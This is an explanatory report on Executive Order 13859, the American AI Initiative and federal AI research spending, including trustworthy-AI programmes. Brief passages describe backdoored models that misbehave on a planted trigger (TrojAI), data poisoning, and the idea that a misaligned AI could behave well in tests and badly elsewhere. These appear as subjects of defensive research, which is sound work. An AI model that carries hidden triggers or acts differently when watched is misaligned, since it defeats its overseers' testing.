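# Executive Order 13859 and the American AI Initiative: Research Funding Priorities and Trustworthy AI

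## What the order told agencies to do

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 February 2019. The order launched the American AI Initiative, a government-wide strategy for keeping the United States ahead in artificial intelligence (AI). It provided no funding, but it required federal agencies to treat AI as a priority when planning their research budgets, open more of their data and computing power to researchers, and prepare guidance for regulators and a plan for technical standards.

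Federal work on AI predated the order. The Obama administration had published a national AI research plan in October 2016, and from 2017 the Trump White House included AI in its annual list of research priorities for agencies. Much of the structure for coordinating this work also existed. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of federal AI duties by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, dates a subcommittee on machine learning to May 2016, a Select Committee on AI to May 2018 and a working group on AI research to July 2018.

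The United States had no overall AI strategy before the order, although several other countries already had one. Canada announced its strategy in March 2017, and China followed that July with its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. MuckRock, in *The Trump administration orders government to speed up its use of AI*, counted 18 nations that had announced strategies after Canada and described Trump's directive as the first American declaration of a government-wide strategy.

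### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch, the departments and agencies that carry out federal law. Its force comes from powers the President already holds under the Constitution or a statute. A President can use one to set priorities and deadlines and demand reports without a vote in Congress, and a later President can revoke it the same way.

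The day after the signing, the think tank American Action Forum pointed out in *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) that executive orders do not apply to independent agencies. The order therefore left out the Federal Trade Commission, which the think tank considered the most important regulator of AI. People also cannot sue to make an agency comply, because section 10 of the order rules out any right that a court could enforce.

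Most importantly for research, only Congress, not the President, can appropriate money. Agencies draft budget proposals and send them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which revises them. The President then sends Congress a budget request for the coming fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year in which it ends. Congress can enact more or less money than the President requested. Agencies then divide the enacted funding among their programmes, which pay for grants and laboratories.

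Congress often gives an agency a broad sum for research and lets it choose how much to spend on a subject like AI. An executive order can therefore influence research spending when agencies write their budget proposals and again when they divide up the money Congress has given them, and Section 4 of the order covers both stages.

### Research budgets

Section 4 covers the agencies that perform or fund research and development (R&D) and that the co-chairs of the Select Committee identify as "implementing agencies". The order does not list them. Their heads "shall consider AI as an agency R&D priority", in line with the yearly priorities memoranda from OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Those memoranda already mentioned AI, so the President was partly repeating an existing instruction.

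Agency heads had to take the priority into account in their budget proposals and spending plans from FY2020 onward. For FY2019, which was already more than four months old, they only had to consider administrative steps to increase the focus on AI. They also had to "budget an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate for this prioritization" and explore collaboration with companies, universities, other levels of government and foreign allies.

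Section 4 also requires agency heads to report every year. After the President's budget request goes to Congress, they must send OMB and OSTP their plans for giving AI priority. Within 90 days of receiving enacted funding, they must identify the programmes that the priority applies to and estimate how much each will spend. The reports go through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program, which coordinates federal computing research. This reporting duty is probably the most useful part of section 4 because it requires a spending figure for each programme, but the section does not require anyone to publish those figures.

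### Data and computing power

AI researchers need data and computing power, and the government has a lot of both. Section 5 required every agency, not just the research funders, to review its data and models for material that outside researchers could use, and to improve the inventories that help people find it. OMB had to invite the public to request datasets, investigate barriers to using them, and update its guidance on inventories. Agencies then had to consider how to improve the data researchers most wanted, and identify what resources the work would take.

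Nearly every call for openness in the section comes with a caution. Before agencies widened access, they had to identify obstacles such as privacy, confidentiality, incompatible file formats, and the security risks of combining datasets.

The order told the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Energy, along with NASA and the National Science Foundation, to give AI work priority on their high-performance computers, for example by assigning it more of the machine time they allocate at their own discretion. It also told the Select Committee to recommend to the President how federally funded AI researchers could make better use of cloud computing.

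### Regulation, standards and the remaining sections

Section 6 called for two documents. One was a memorandum from OMB to all agencies on how to approach regulating AI. It had to support innovation while upholding civil liberties and privacy, and to consider ways to reduce barriers to using AI. OMB had to publish a draft for comment first. (This was a second place where the order sought direct public feedback, although MuckRock reported that the request for data suggestions was the only one.) Agencies with regulatory powers had 180 days from the memorandum to send OMB their plans for following it. OMB issued the final version about 15 months late, which delayed those plans too.

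The other document was a plan from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department. Technical standards are agreed specifications, such as definitions of terms or test methods, and private bodies write most of them in the United States. NIST had to plan how the government would take part in that work "in support of reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies". The plan had to cover the government's most pressing needs for standards, the standards bodies that agencies should join, and the prospects for American leadership in standard-setting. Section 6 did not require NIST to write standards itself or to fund research.

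Section 7 directed agencies that award educational grants to consider AI a priority in their existing fellowship and service programmes, with a preference for American citizens. Section 8 ordered an action plan, which could be classified, to protect the American advantage in AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

Counting from 11 February 2019, the deadlines fell as follows.

| Deadline | Who | Duty |
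|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2019 (90 days) | OMB | Invite public requests for federal data and models; with the Select Committee, investigate barriers to their use |
| 12 May 2019 (90 days) | Select Committee | Recommend steps on AI education and the workforce |
| 11 June 2019 (120 days) | OMB | Update guidance on data and source code inventories |
| 11 June 2019 (120 days) | National security adviser, with OSTP and others | Give the President the plan for protecting the US advantage |
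| 10 August 2019 (180 days) | Agencies | Consider ways to improve priority data |
| 10 August 2019 (180 days) | Select Committee | Report on cloud computing |
| 10 August 2019 (180 days) | OMB | Issue the regulatory memorandum |
| 10 August 2019 (180 days) | NIST | Issue the standards plan |
| 180 days after the OMB memorandum | Agencies with regulatory powers | Submit plans for following it |
| Yearly, within 90 days of enacted funding | Agencies that perform or fund AI research | Identify AI programmes and estimate spending on each |

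### How much the duties bound anyone

The order's wording makes compliance with some duties easier to verify than with others. NIST "shall issue" a plan and OMB "shall publish" a notice, so anyone can check whether and when each document came out. Agency heads "shall consider" AI as a research priority, which they can do without changing anything. The order uses the same verb for improving priority data in section 5 and for the fellowships in section 7. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate to their respective agencies' missions" loosen the duty further.

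The order tells agencies to budget an amount for AI research but lets each agency decide what amount is appropriate. It sets no figure, share of the research budget or baseline for measuring an increase. American Action Forum noted that the order also never mentions raising total federal research spending.

Under section 10, agencies shall carry out the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the duty to do something lapses in practice if Congress doesn't fund it. The section also preserves OMB's budget powers, so OMB could still reject an AI funding increase that an agency had proposed in response to section 4.

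The clauses in section 10 are boilerplate, so it would be a mistake to read too much into them. They recur almost word for word in the 2025 AI orders reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an annotated copy of part of the US Code. They also appear in Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That later order differs from Executive Order 13859 in its verbs. It gave named officials 30 days to "form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", an instruction that is much harder to satisfy through consideration alone.

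Even a soft instruction from the President has some influence, because OMB reviews every agency's budget proposal and an agency that ignored a stated presidential priority might have to explain why. Section 4's influence therefore depended on how hard the White House pressed agencies, which is not clear from the order's text alone.

### What "trustworthy" meant

The order does not define trustworthy AI. Section 9 defines only "open data" and "artificial intelligence", and it oddly defines the second as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". The government used "trustworthy AI" as an umbrella term for AI that is reliable, safe, secure, explainable and fair. According to GAO's summary, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 requires NIST to develop common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including transparency, privacy, robustness, bias and interpretability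 (how far people can understand why a system produces its outputs).

Trustworthy AI is much broader than AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model that does exactly the job its makers wanted but leaks patient records isn't trustworthy, even though nothing is wrong with its goals. The two fields overlap, since work on robustness or interpretability can help with alignment. But the money an agency reports spending on trustworthy AI often has nothing to do with alignment.

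The word "trustworthy" occurs once in the order, in the NIST clause of section 6. "Trust" occurs several more times, always referring to the public's attitude rather than to a quality of the system, and people can trust a bad system. The order mentions safety mostly as something for agencies to protect when they release data, though a principle in section 1 calls for reducing barriers to "safe testing and deployment".

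Section 4, which deals with research budgets, covers AI research in general and does not mention safety or trust. An agency could have complied in full by funding faster image recognition. The clause that mentions trustworthy systems concerns standards and provides no research budget.

At the time, MuckRock found few specifics on how the government would address ethical concerns. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the outlet that the report from the White House's 2018 AI summit did not contain the words accountability, transparency, ethics or fairness.

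### Legal standing today

The 2019 order is still in force after two changes of President. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed its best-known successor, Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, with over 100 requirements for agencies. Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

In a September 2025 survey, GAO identified 94 current AI requirements with government-wide scope or implications, 13 of which come from the 2019 order. Five are from section 4, four from section 5, three from section 7 and none from section 6, and one is the general list of objectives in section 2. GAO counted only requirements with ongoing or forthcoming deliverables, which excluded one-off tasks like the NIST plan and left mostly open-ended duties to consider, explore and prioritise. NIST's continuing work on trustworthy AI is now based on statutes,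 mainly the 2020 Act and the CHIPS Act of 2022, and would not end if a President revoked the order.

A requirement can appear on GAO's list even if no one is carrying it out. One of the 13 requires the Select Committee to advise the National Council for the American Worker, which OSTP says no longer exists. GAO listed the requirement because the order "remains in effect".

Nothing in 2026 appears to have changed this. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, deals with cyber defence and a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to powerful AI models. The text printed in the Federal Register neither mentions nor revokes the 2019 order. When Trump has wanted to cancel an earlier AI order, he has cited it by number. His July 2025 order on data centres, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, has a separate section revoking Biden's Executive Order 14141.

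On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), requires agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI and that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Stanciuc reports no repeal of earlier AI orders.

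## What happened to federal AI research budgets

Critics immediately complained that the order brought no new money. The next day, Darrell West predicted in the Brookings Institution's *Assessing Trump's artificial intelligence executive order* that without additional funding the initiative "likely will fall flat". In *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding*, written for the news service Bloomberg Government, Cornillie pointed out that China's strategy had an investment package and long-term milestones, while the American one had neither. Vanian (2019), in *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money*, made a similar comparison with France, which had promised nearly $1.85bn by 2022, and the United Kingdom, which had promised $1.3bn.

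This complaint was partly unfair, since an executive order cannot appropriate money. But a President can ask Congress for more, and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that Trump should. In a statement that Vanian quoted, Castro said an initiative meant to be transformative would have to do more than "reprogram existing funds".

According to Cornillie, there was also no official estimate of how much the government was already spending on AI. Bloomberg Government had counted about $592m in unclassified AI contracts for FY2018, while the Pentagon's FY2019 request alone included about $1.9bn for AI-related programmes. A co-founder of OpenAI had told Congress that unclassified AI spending totalled $1.1bn.

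In September 2019, the administration published the first agency-by-agency account of AI research spending outside defence. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, said the breakdown would help the government find "opportunities for future investment", Federal News Network reported. The account contained very little new money, so Anthony Robbins of the chipmaker Nvidia was premature in saying it had ended the industry's fear that the order was an unfunded mandate.

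### How the government counts AI research

NITRD sorts federal computing research into categories by subject, such as robotics or cybersecurity. For FY2020 it added an AI category, bringing the total to 11. Because the order's definition of AI was circular, NITRD used its own to decide what belonged in the category. That definition covers research that helps computers do tasks that have traditionally required human intelligence.

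Agencies report each project under its main subject. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019), which contains the first accounts, puts general methods for machine vision in the AI category but a robot that uses machine vision under robotics. It counts research on how attackers could exploit flaws in an AI system's goals as AI, and research that uses AI to defend ordinary networks as cybersecurity. Agencies then estimate how much of the work in the other ten categories involves AI, and NITRD adds those estimates to the AI total.

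For FY2020 the President requested $654.4m in the AI category and $319.1m for AI work in the other categories, a total of $973.5m. The request included $487.6m for the National Science Foundation (NSF), almost exactly half the total, $202.5m for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and about $162m for the Department of Energy.

The total leaves out defence, because the Pentagon's figures were "not publicly available". Kratsios put military AI spending at close to $1bn, so the published total may have covered only about half of federal AI research. (The secrecy was not absolute. Five months later the White House published an AI research budget for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.)

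No comparable total exists for earlier years either. The National Science and Technology Council warned readers not to compare the $973.5m with any previous figure, because the definition and the reporting process were new. Federal News Network nevertheless made an unsound comparison, reporting that AI research spending had nearly doubled since 2016.

The accounts are also less detailed than the programme-by-programme estimates that section 4 requires from agencies. The published tables give figures only by agency and category, with no line for safety or trustworthiness.

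### Did AI get priority in the first request?

Agencies recalculated their FY2018 and FY2019 figures for the AI category, so that part of the total can be compared across years. The category rose 1.6%, no more than inflation, from an estimated $644.2m in FY2019 to $654.4m in the FY2020 request. It had grown 15% the year before, from $560.3m, but that increase was unrelated to the order.

But the President requested less money for computing research overall. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019) put the cut to all NITRD research at $195m, or 3.4%. Without the Pentagon, whose AI work is missing from the count anyway, the cut was 5.3%. The request protected AI from the cuts, though not at every agency.

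| Agency | AI category, FY2019 estimate ($m) | AI category, FY2020 request ($m) | Change in AI category | Change in all NITRD research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 72.5 | 108.0 | +49.0% | +6.9% |
| NIST | 12.9 | 20.3 | +57.4% | +4.6% |
| NSF | 239.9 | 245.6 | +2.4% | −6.5% |
| NIH | 236.7 | 202.5 | −14.4% | −14.5% |
| All agencies | 644.2 | 654.4 | +1.6% | −3.4% |

AI was the only one of NSF's 11 categories to grow. At NIST, AI grew while the other categories stayed flat. The request cut AI at NIH by the same proportion as everything else there, although the National Science and Technology Council wrote that NIH was giving "higher priority" to AI.

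The FY2020 request is a weak test of the order's effect on budgets. The President sent it to Congress in March 2019, a month after signing the order, so agencies would have drafted most of it before he signed. The FY2021 request is a fairer test.

### The pledge to double AI research

For FY2021, the President requested about $1.5bn for AI research outside defence, 54% more than in the FY2020 request, according to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*. The White House said that the American AI Initiative had directed agencies to prioritise AI and that this budget "delivers on this request". The proposed budget included more than $830m for NSF, an increase of over 70%, and $125m for the Energy Department's Office of Science, an increase of $54m.

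The request came with a pledge to double non-defence AI research by 2022. AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020), a reprint of an OSTP press release, gives the FY2020 request as the baseline, so the target was about $1.95bn in FY2022.

Using Trump's FY2020 request as the baseline made the pledge easier to keep. Congress had already provided an estimated $1.118bn for AI research that year, 15% more than he had requested, and doubling that amount would have taken about $2.24bn.

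For FY2022, President Joe Biden requested $1.7bn for civilian AI research, which FedScoop reported as an 8.8% increase on the $1.5bn enacted for FY2021. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) puts the amount enacted for FY2022 at $1.728bn, which was 78% above the baseline and about $219m short of doubling it.

Actual spending may have come closer to the target. Agencies spent $1.754bn in FY2021, about $200m more than the enacted estimate, and a similar overrun in FY2022 would have brought the total near it. But a large part of the growth came from changes in what agencies counted.

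### Order, Congress or counting?

The total grew by $780m between the FY2020 request and actual spending in FY2021. Broken down by agency, the growth looks like this.

| Agency | FY2020 request ($m) | FY2021 actual ($m) | Increase ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 202.5 | 525.3 | 322.8 |
| NSF | 487.6 | 673.6 | 186.0 |
| Agriculture | 4.4 | 145.2 | 140.8 |
| Energy | 162.4 | 240.1 | 77.7 |
| All others | 116.6 | 169.5 | 52.9 |
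| Total | 973.5 | 1,753.7 | 780.2 |

The largest increase, at NIH, almost certainly comes from a change in counting. In the FY2020 accounts, NIH reported no AI work outside the AI category. In the FY2021 figures, it reported $347m of such work, while its spending in the AI category fell to $178m. NIH had surely been using machine learning in its data and computing research before then without reporting it as AI.

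Without that $347m, funding for AI research outside defence was about $1.41bn in FY2021, 44% above the baseline. The same adjustment reduces the FY2022 figure to about $1.36bn, 40% above the baseline. When the same categories of research are counted each year, the government fell far short of the doubling target.

The Agriculture figure is also somewhat suspect. The department's grant-making institute reported the same $123.9m for AI in FY2021, FY2022 and FY2023, which looks more like a standing estimate than a sum of individual grants. The department's in-house research service, which was not in the FY2020 table, added $21.3m. There may still have been a real increase, since Trump's FY2021 request included $100m in farm research grants for "advanced technology, including AI".

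A less important accounting change involved the National AI Research Institutes, a group of university centres led by NSF, which NITRD notes first appeared in the FY2022 report. The institutes accounted for $96m in FY2021, but some of that was probably already in the totals, since NSF had listed them among its AI programmes in 2019.

The case for crediting the order is strongest for the increases at NSF and the Department of Energy. These came to $264m, about a third of the total growth, and the first budget request written after the order included large AI increases for both agencies. Still, it is hard to say how much the order added, because AI had been on the White House's list of research priorities since 2017 and AI spending was already growing quickly in FY2019.

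Congress, which had to provide the money, gave more than the President asked for in FY2020. In FY2021 it enacted a total close to the request, but NSF spent over $150 million less on AI than Trump had sought. Because Congress usually funds NSF with a broad sum, the shortfall could reflect NSF's own choices as well as the appropriation.

Congress also required yearly reporting of AI research spending in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, so the reporting that began because of the order would now continue without it. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2022 NITRD NAIIO Supplement* (2021) was the first edition to cover the National AI Initiative.

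### Totals since FY2022

The figures for later years appear to show much faster growth, largely because they include defence. The Pentagon began reporting its AI research in the November 2022 accounts, which added $656m to the FY2021 total. NITRD's dashboard still labels its totals "nondefense", but its list of agencies includes several Pentagon offices.

| Fiscal year and stage | Without defence ($m) | With defence ($m) |
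|---|---|---|
| FY2020 request | 973.5 | |
| FY2020 enacted (estimate) | 1,118 | |
| FY2021 request | 1,503 | |
| FY2021 actual | 1,753.7 | 2,409.6 |
| FY2022 enacted | 1,728.2 | 2,550.3 |
| FY2023 request | 1,844.2 | 2,647.3 |
| FY2023 actual | | 3,121.9 |
| FY2024 enacted | | 2,977.5 |
| FY2024 actual | | 3,911.3 |
| FY2025 request | | 3,316.1 |
| FY2025 estimate | | 4,191.3 |
| FY2026 request | | 2,822.8 |

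(The FY2024 actual and FY2025 estimate include supplemental funding, which the earlier rows leave out.)

Federal AI research funding outside defence was roughly $2.4bn in FY2023, more than double the original $973.5m. The full FY2023 figure of $3.12bn is more than triple the original, but it includes defence spending. The $2.4bn excludes $576m of Pentagon money that NITRD's FY2025 accounts show in the AI category for FY2023, and about $150m for Pentagon AI work in other categories, based on the FY2023 request. The increase is measured a year after the deadline and includes NIH's wider count.

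The newest accounts, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), raise the figures again. They put actual FY2024 spending at $3.91bn, whereas the previous edition reported $2.98bn as enacted for that year. Supplemental funding explains a small part of the gap. The Council also says that agencies tend to spend more than planned in priority areas because they receive and fund more proposals.

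NIH's counting method explains another part of the increase. In the 2022 accounts, NIH classed 17.8% of its research on large-scale data as AI in each of the three years covered. In the 2026 accounts, the share is 40.3% in all three years, so NIH seems to apply a fixed percentage to the whole category instead of adding up projects. AI probably became more common in medical research between the two accounts, but raising the percentage added about $300m to the FY2024 total.

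These problems make the accounts a poor measure of how fast AI research has grown. They are more useful for comparing years within a single edition, where agencies mostly count the same way.

### The FY2026 and FY2027 requests

Trump's FY2026 request would cut AI research funding by 33% from the FY2025 estimate, from $4.19bn to $2.82bn. Total NITRD research funding would also fall by 33%, from $11.6bn to $7.8bn, so by this measure AI had no priority over other NITRD research.

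The AI category itself would be cut less, by 22%, while AI work in other categories would fall by 46%. As in the FY2020 request, research labelled as AI was partly protected from the cuts around it, but this time those cuts were much deeper and the AI category would shrink too. Computing would also be cut more than research in general. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, calculated that the request for all federal research and development was 6% below the FY2025 level.

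NIH's AI research would take the largest cut in dollars, about $517m, followed by NSF's at about $373m. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the administration proposed cutting NSF's total budget by $4.9bn, to $3.9bn, but urged Congress to maintain funding for AI and quantum research at current levels. The National Science and Technology Council's tables, however, show NSF's AI category falling from $549m to $412m, and its AI research across all categories falling by 42%, from $890m to $517m. The call for level funding may have covered a narrower set of programmes.

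The Council attributes the overall reductions to estimates of actual spending usually exceeding requests and to agencies looking for savings. The first reason can explain small differences, but not why NSF's computing research would fall by more than half.

Congress decides how much funding AI research receives, and the Council cautions that its FY2026 figures may differ from final spending. The figures therefore don't establish that AI research shrank by a third that year.

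The White House published its FY2027 request in April 2026. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, reported that it includes $1.2bn for AI supercomputers while cutting non-defence research by 10%. NITRD normally counts supercomputers under computing infrastructure, so its AI category might not rise even if Congress funded them.

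## Which trustworthy-AI research was funded

None of these totals shows how much money went to making AI safe and trustworthy, because the accounts don't list it separately. The FY2020 accounts list programmes on safety, ethics and evaluation, but don't give amounts for them.

### Why nobody can calculate the share

The programme list in the FY2020 accounts has 29 entries for AI. The National Science and Technology Council put six of them under safety and security, two under ethics, one under measurement, and one, a programme on fairness, under partnerships with industry. Those ten are about a third of the list but may have received far less than a third of the money. The list puts a NIST project on attacks against AI alongside AI Next, a campaign on which DARPA wanted to spend $2bn over five years, according to the trade publication Inside Defense.

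The headings are also loosely applied. One of the two ethics entries is a farm research programme that looks at data sharing and the "digital divide", and the other studies the future of work. AI Next covers high-performance AI as well as robustness and adversarial attacks, so even its full budget would not show how much DARPA spent on trustworthy AI.

Several of the best-known trust programmes fall outside the $973.5m total. DARPA runs one, but the total excludes its AI work. Two more belong to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies and has no row in the tables. NIH, the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Energy account for $403m, or 41%, of the total. None of the ten entries is theirs, though they may have funded some trust research within medical or scientific projects. The Energy Department's fossil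 fuel office alone requested more for AI ($37m) than all of NIST ($23.8m).

The government could have published amounts for individual programmes. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), its budget submission to Congress, routinely lists them, such as $21.8m in FY2019 for a programme to find threats on large computer networks. It also lists a request of $161.2m for an applied research project with "artificial intelligence" in its name. DARPA dated the document March 2019, six months before the Council wrote that DARPA's AI figures were not publicly available.

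Even if the White House had published the programme estimates that section 4 of the order requires, someone would still have had to decide which programmes counted as research on trustworthy AI.

### The 2019 strategic plan

The closest thing to federal guidance on which trustworthy-AI research to fund is the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (June 2019). In his cover letter, Michael Kratsios presents the plan as support for the order, but the administration had asked for this update to the plan in August 2018, six months before Trump signed the order. The plan contains no budgets and leaves specific research agendas to the agencies.

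Seven of the eight strategies in the 2019 update come from NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which the Obama administration issued in 2016. The new strategy concerns partnerships with industry, universities and allies. Nearly 50 researchers and organisations commented on the 2016 plan in 2018. None asked the government to drop a strategy, and many wanted more attention to trustworthy AI. *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019), a notice from the civil liberties group EPIC, highlights the strategies on ethics, safety and measurement, all of which date from the 2016 plan and so predate the order.

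Strategy 3 covers the ethical, legal and social implications of AI and treats them largely as design problems. It calls for research on how to build systems whose decisions people can inspect for bias, and on how to put ethical principles into software. Both editions describe a design that pairs the working AI with a second program that assesses whether each action is legal and ethical. The 2019 edition adds that AI must be "trustworthy" and urges agencies to keep sponsoring research and bringing experts together.

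Strategy 4, on safety and security, changed more. Both editions identify four sources of danger:

- environments too complex to test exhaustively
- behaviour that a system learns after its release
- goals that programmers specify badly
- unpredictable interactions with people

Both also warn of adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has subtly altered to make a system err, and of data poisoning, which corrupts the training data so that a system learns the wrong thing. The 2019 edition adds model inversion, which extracts private information from a trained model. The National Science and Technology Council conceded that technical solutions "remain elusive". It also called for methods of safely testing and containing AI that keep up with AI's growing capability.

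Strategy 6 deals with measurement. The Council wrote that by 2019, work on standards had outpaced the creation of new benchmarks, particularly for trustworthiness. Developers had many more tests for error rates and computing speed than for fairness. This gap also matters for funding, because an agency that cannot measure trustworthiness will struggle to show that its research has improved it.

### The named programmes

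Most of the programmes are also older than the order.

| Programme | Funder | Subject | First public date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | Systems that explain their decisions | August 2016 |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Finding hidden sabotage in AI models | December 2018 |
| Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS) | IARPA | Protecting private training data | December 2018 |
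| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) | DARPA | Resisting deceptive inputs | February 2019, days before the order |
| Fairness in AI | NSF and Amazon | Detecting and reducing bias | March 2019 |
| Secure AI | NIST | Weaknesses of AI under attack | By September 2019 |
| National AI Research Institutes | NSF and partners | Many, including trust | First awards August 2020 |

Gunning (2016) presented DARPA's programme to prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, two and a half years before Trump signed the order. XAI addressed a trade-off in machine learning: the methods that perform best are often the hardest to understand. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that researchers tried to build more explainable models, design better ways of presenting the explanations, and learn what people psychologically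 need from an explanation.

DARPA's programme web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes two test areas: classification, for intelligence analysts who sift through data, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), for autonomous machines. The final product would be a software library that defence and commercial developers could reuse.

One XAI system identified a picture of a bird as a downy woodpecker and wrote that it was black and white with a red spot on its crown. C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, reported that a second neural network, trained together with the image classifier, wrote the explanation. The explanation may describe what the classifier relied on, or it may just be a plausible description of a woodpecker.

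TrojAI addresses attacks in which someone tampers with a model's training so that it works normally until it encounters a particular trigger. For instance, a driving system might recognise every stop sign except those with a certain sticker. Ordinary testing will miss the problem unless the testers happen to include the trigger, so IARPA funded tools for inspecting finished models. Its sister programme, SAILS, funded work on defences against attempts to recover sensitive training data from a model.

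NIST's Secure AI project was meant to catalogue AI's vulnerabilities and make AI methods more resistant to attack. Its budget is not in the accounts, but it cannot have been more than the $23.8m requested for all of NIST's AI research. GARD, which had a similar aim, is missing from the Council's programme list, so that list is incomplete.

NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10m over three years to a programme on fairness in AI, for research on subjects such as bias, transparency and accountability. They announced it about six weeks after the order, so they had probably planned it beforehand. The National Science and Technology Council described the programme's purpose partly as improving public "acceptance" of AI, which resembles the order's use of "trust" for the public's attitude. NSF also ran a less prominent programme with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits,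 on the safety, robustness and social effects of AI.

Some federally funded research in this period produced discouraging results. C4ISRNET cited two findings from a November 2019 White House progress report on work since 2016. In the first, NSF-funded researchers found that common fairness criteria generally do not improve people's well-being over time and can harm them. In the second, researchers broke several apparently strong defences against adversarial examples.

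C4ISRNET found the OSTP report light on detail about fairness. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, had made bias a "priority issue" without explaining how this guided its research. MeriTalk's *Feds Advancing AI R&D, OSTP Report Finds* noted that the report covered 23 agencies and that the White House called its entries "highlights". NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), whose full title includes "Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence R&D", also gives examples of investments.

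### The AI institutes

The National AI Research Institutes are the largest of these programmes to begin after the order. In its entry in the FY2020 accounts, NSF proposed that they study the safety, security, robustness and explainability of AI. The entry also covered basic machine learning, farming, transport, medicine, training for researchers and access to computing.

NSF and the Department of Agriculture announced the first seven AI research institutes in August 2020, with about $140m over five years, or roughly $20m each. One, led by the University of Oklahoma, has "trustworthy" in its name and works on trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography. Two of the others work on agriculture, and the remaining four cover the foundations of machine learning, education, chemistry and physics. An institute for trustworthy AI in law and society, led by the University of Maryland,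 followed in 2023.

The institutes are the only programme in the table for which NITRD publishes a separate budget. It puts their funding at $118.5m in FY2023 and $69m in FY2024, with $72.3m requested for FY2025. Most of the fall came from the Department of Agriculture, whose contribution dropped from $40m to $8m. This could reflect the timing of multi-year awards more than a loss of interest.

Even in FY2023, the institutes received less than 4% of federal AI research funding. The figures also cover every institute, including those that use AI to find new molecules or grow crops, so they are a poor measure of spending on trustworthy-AI research.

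### Did trust research share in the growth?

The order arguably helped trustworthy-AI research by raising the priority of AI as a whole. The 2019 plan already named ethics and safety among the government's research goals, so agencies that expanded their AI budgets had official backing for spending some of the increase on those two areas. NSF had the largest AI budget outside defence and funded both Fairness in AI and most of the institutes. Its spending on trustworthy AI very likely rose in absolute terms.

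Agencies had no target for trustworthy-AI research, so they were free to put all of the growth in AI funding into applications or more capable systems. The largest increase in the AI category of the FY2020 request was for the Energy Department, mainly to develop AI for science and for use at its research facilities.

The FY2020 request would raise the budget of DARPA's applied AI project by 66%, from $96.9m in FY2019 to $161.2m. DARPA described the goal as making machines "trusted partners to human operators", but the abilities it listed were understanding speech, answering questions, reasoning and learning from experience. These would all make a system more capable without necessarily making it more trustworthy.

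Congress was no more specific. Before the order, it added $25m to this project for FY2019 and, according to DARPA's budget, another $15m to the agency's basic research, both under the general label "Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence".

Most of the growth in funding probably went to applications and capability, and trust research grew from a small base. The named programmes and the agency totals both support this conclusion, but neither is enough to prove it.

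The order contains little about ethics in research, but critics who said it neglected ethics altogether went too far. Even Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor and one of the order's harsher critics, who dismissed it as mostly rhetoric in JURIST's *President Trump and the Myth of American AI*, welcomed its "repeated nods to civil liberties and privacy". Calo argued that real change, including any safety standards, would have to come from Congress. Calo also wanted the government to stop buying AI systems that nobody could audit or challenge. That might have done more for trustworthy AI than another research priority, but the order did not include it.

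### How close the research came to alignment

The government had alignment in view before the order. The 2016 plan has a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which considers AI systems that may one day rewrite their own software. It calls for research on four things:

- monitoring whether a system still pursues its designers' original goals
- confining systems while people evaluate them
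- inferring users' values and intentions
- designing values that a system cannot modify away

The 2019 plan repeats the passage word for word. Both editions also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped define the field.

Judging by the Council's descriptions, none of the ten programmes directly addressed these four topics. TrojAI probably came closest. It looked for triggers that a human attacker had planted in a model. A misaligned AI could also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, so tools for finding hidden behaviour might help with both problems, but a planted trigger is different from a bad goal that a model develops in training. XAI overlapped somewhat with interpretability research, though its main aim was to help users understand and manage AI systems. SAILS was about privacy and had little to do with alignment.

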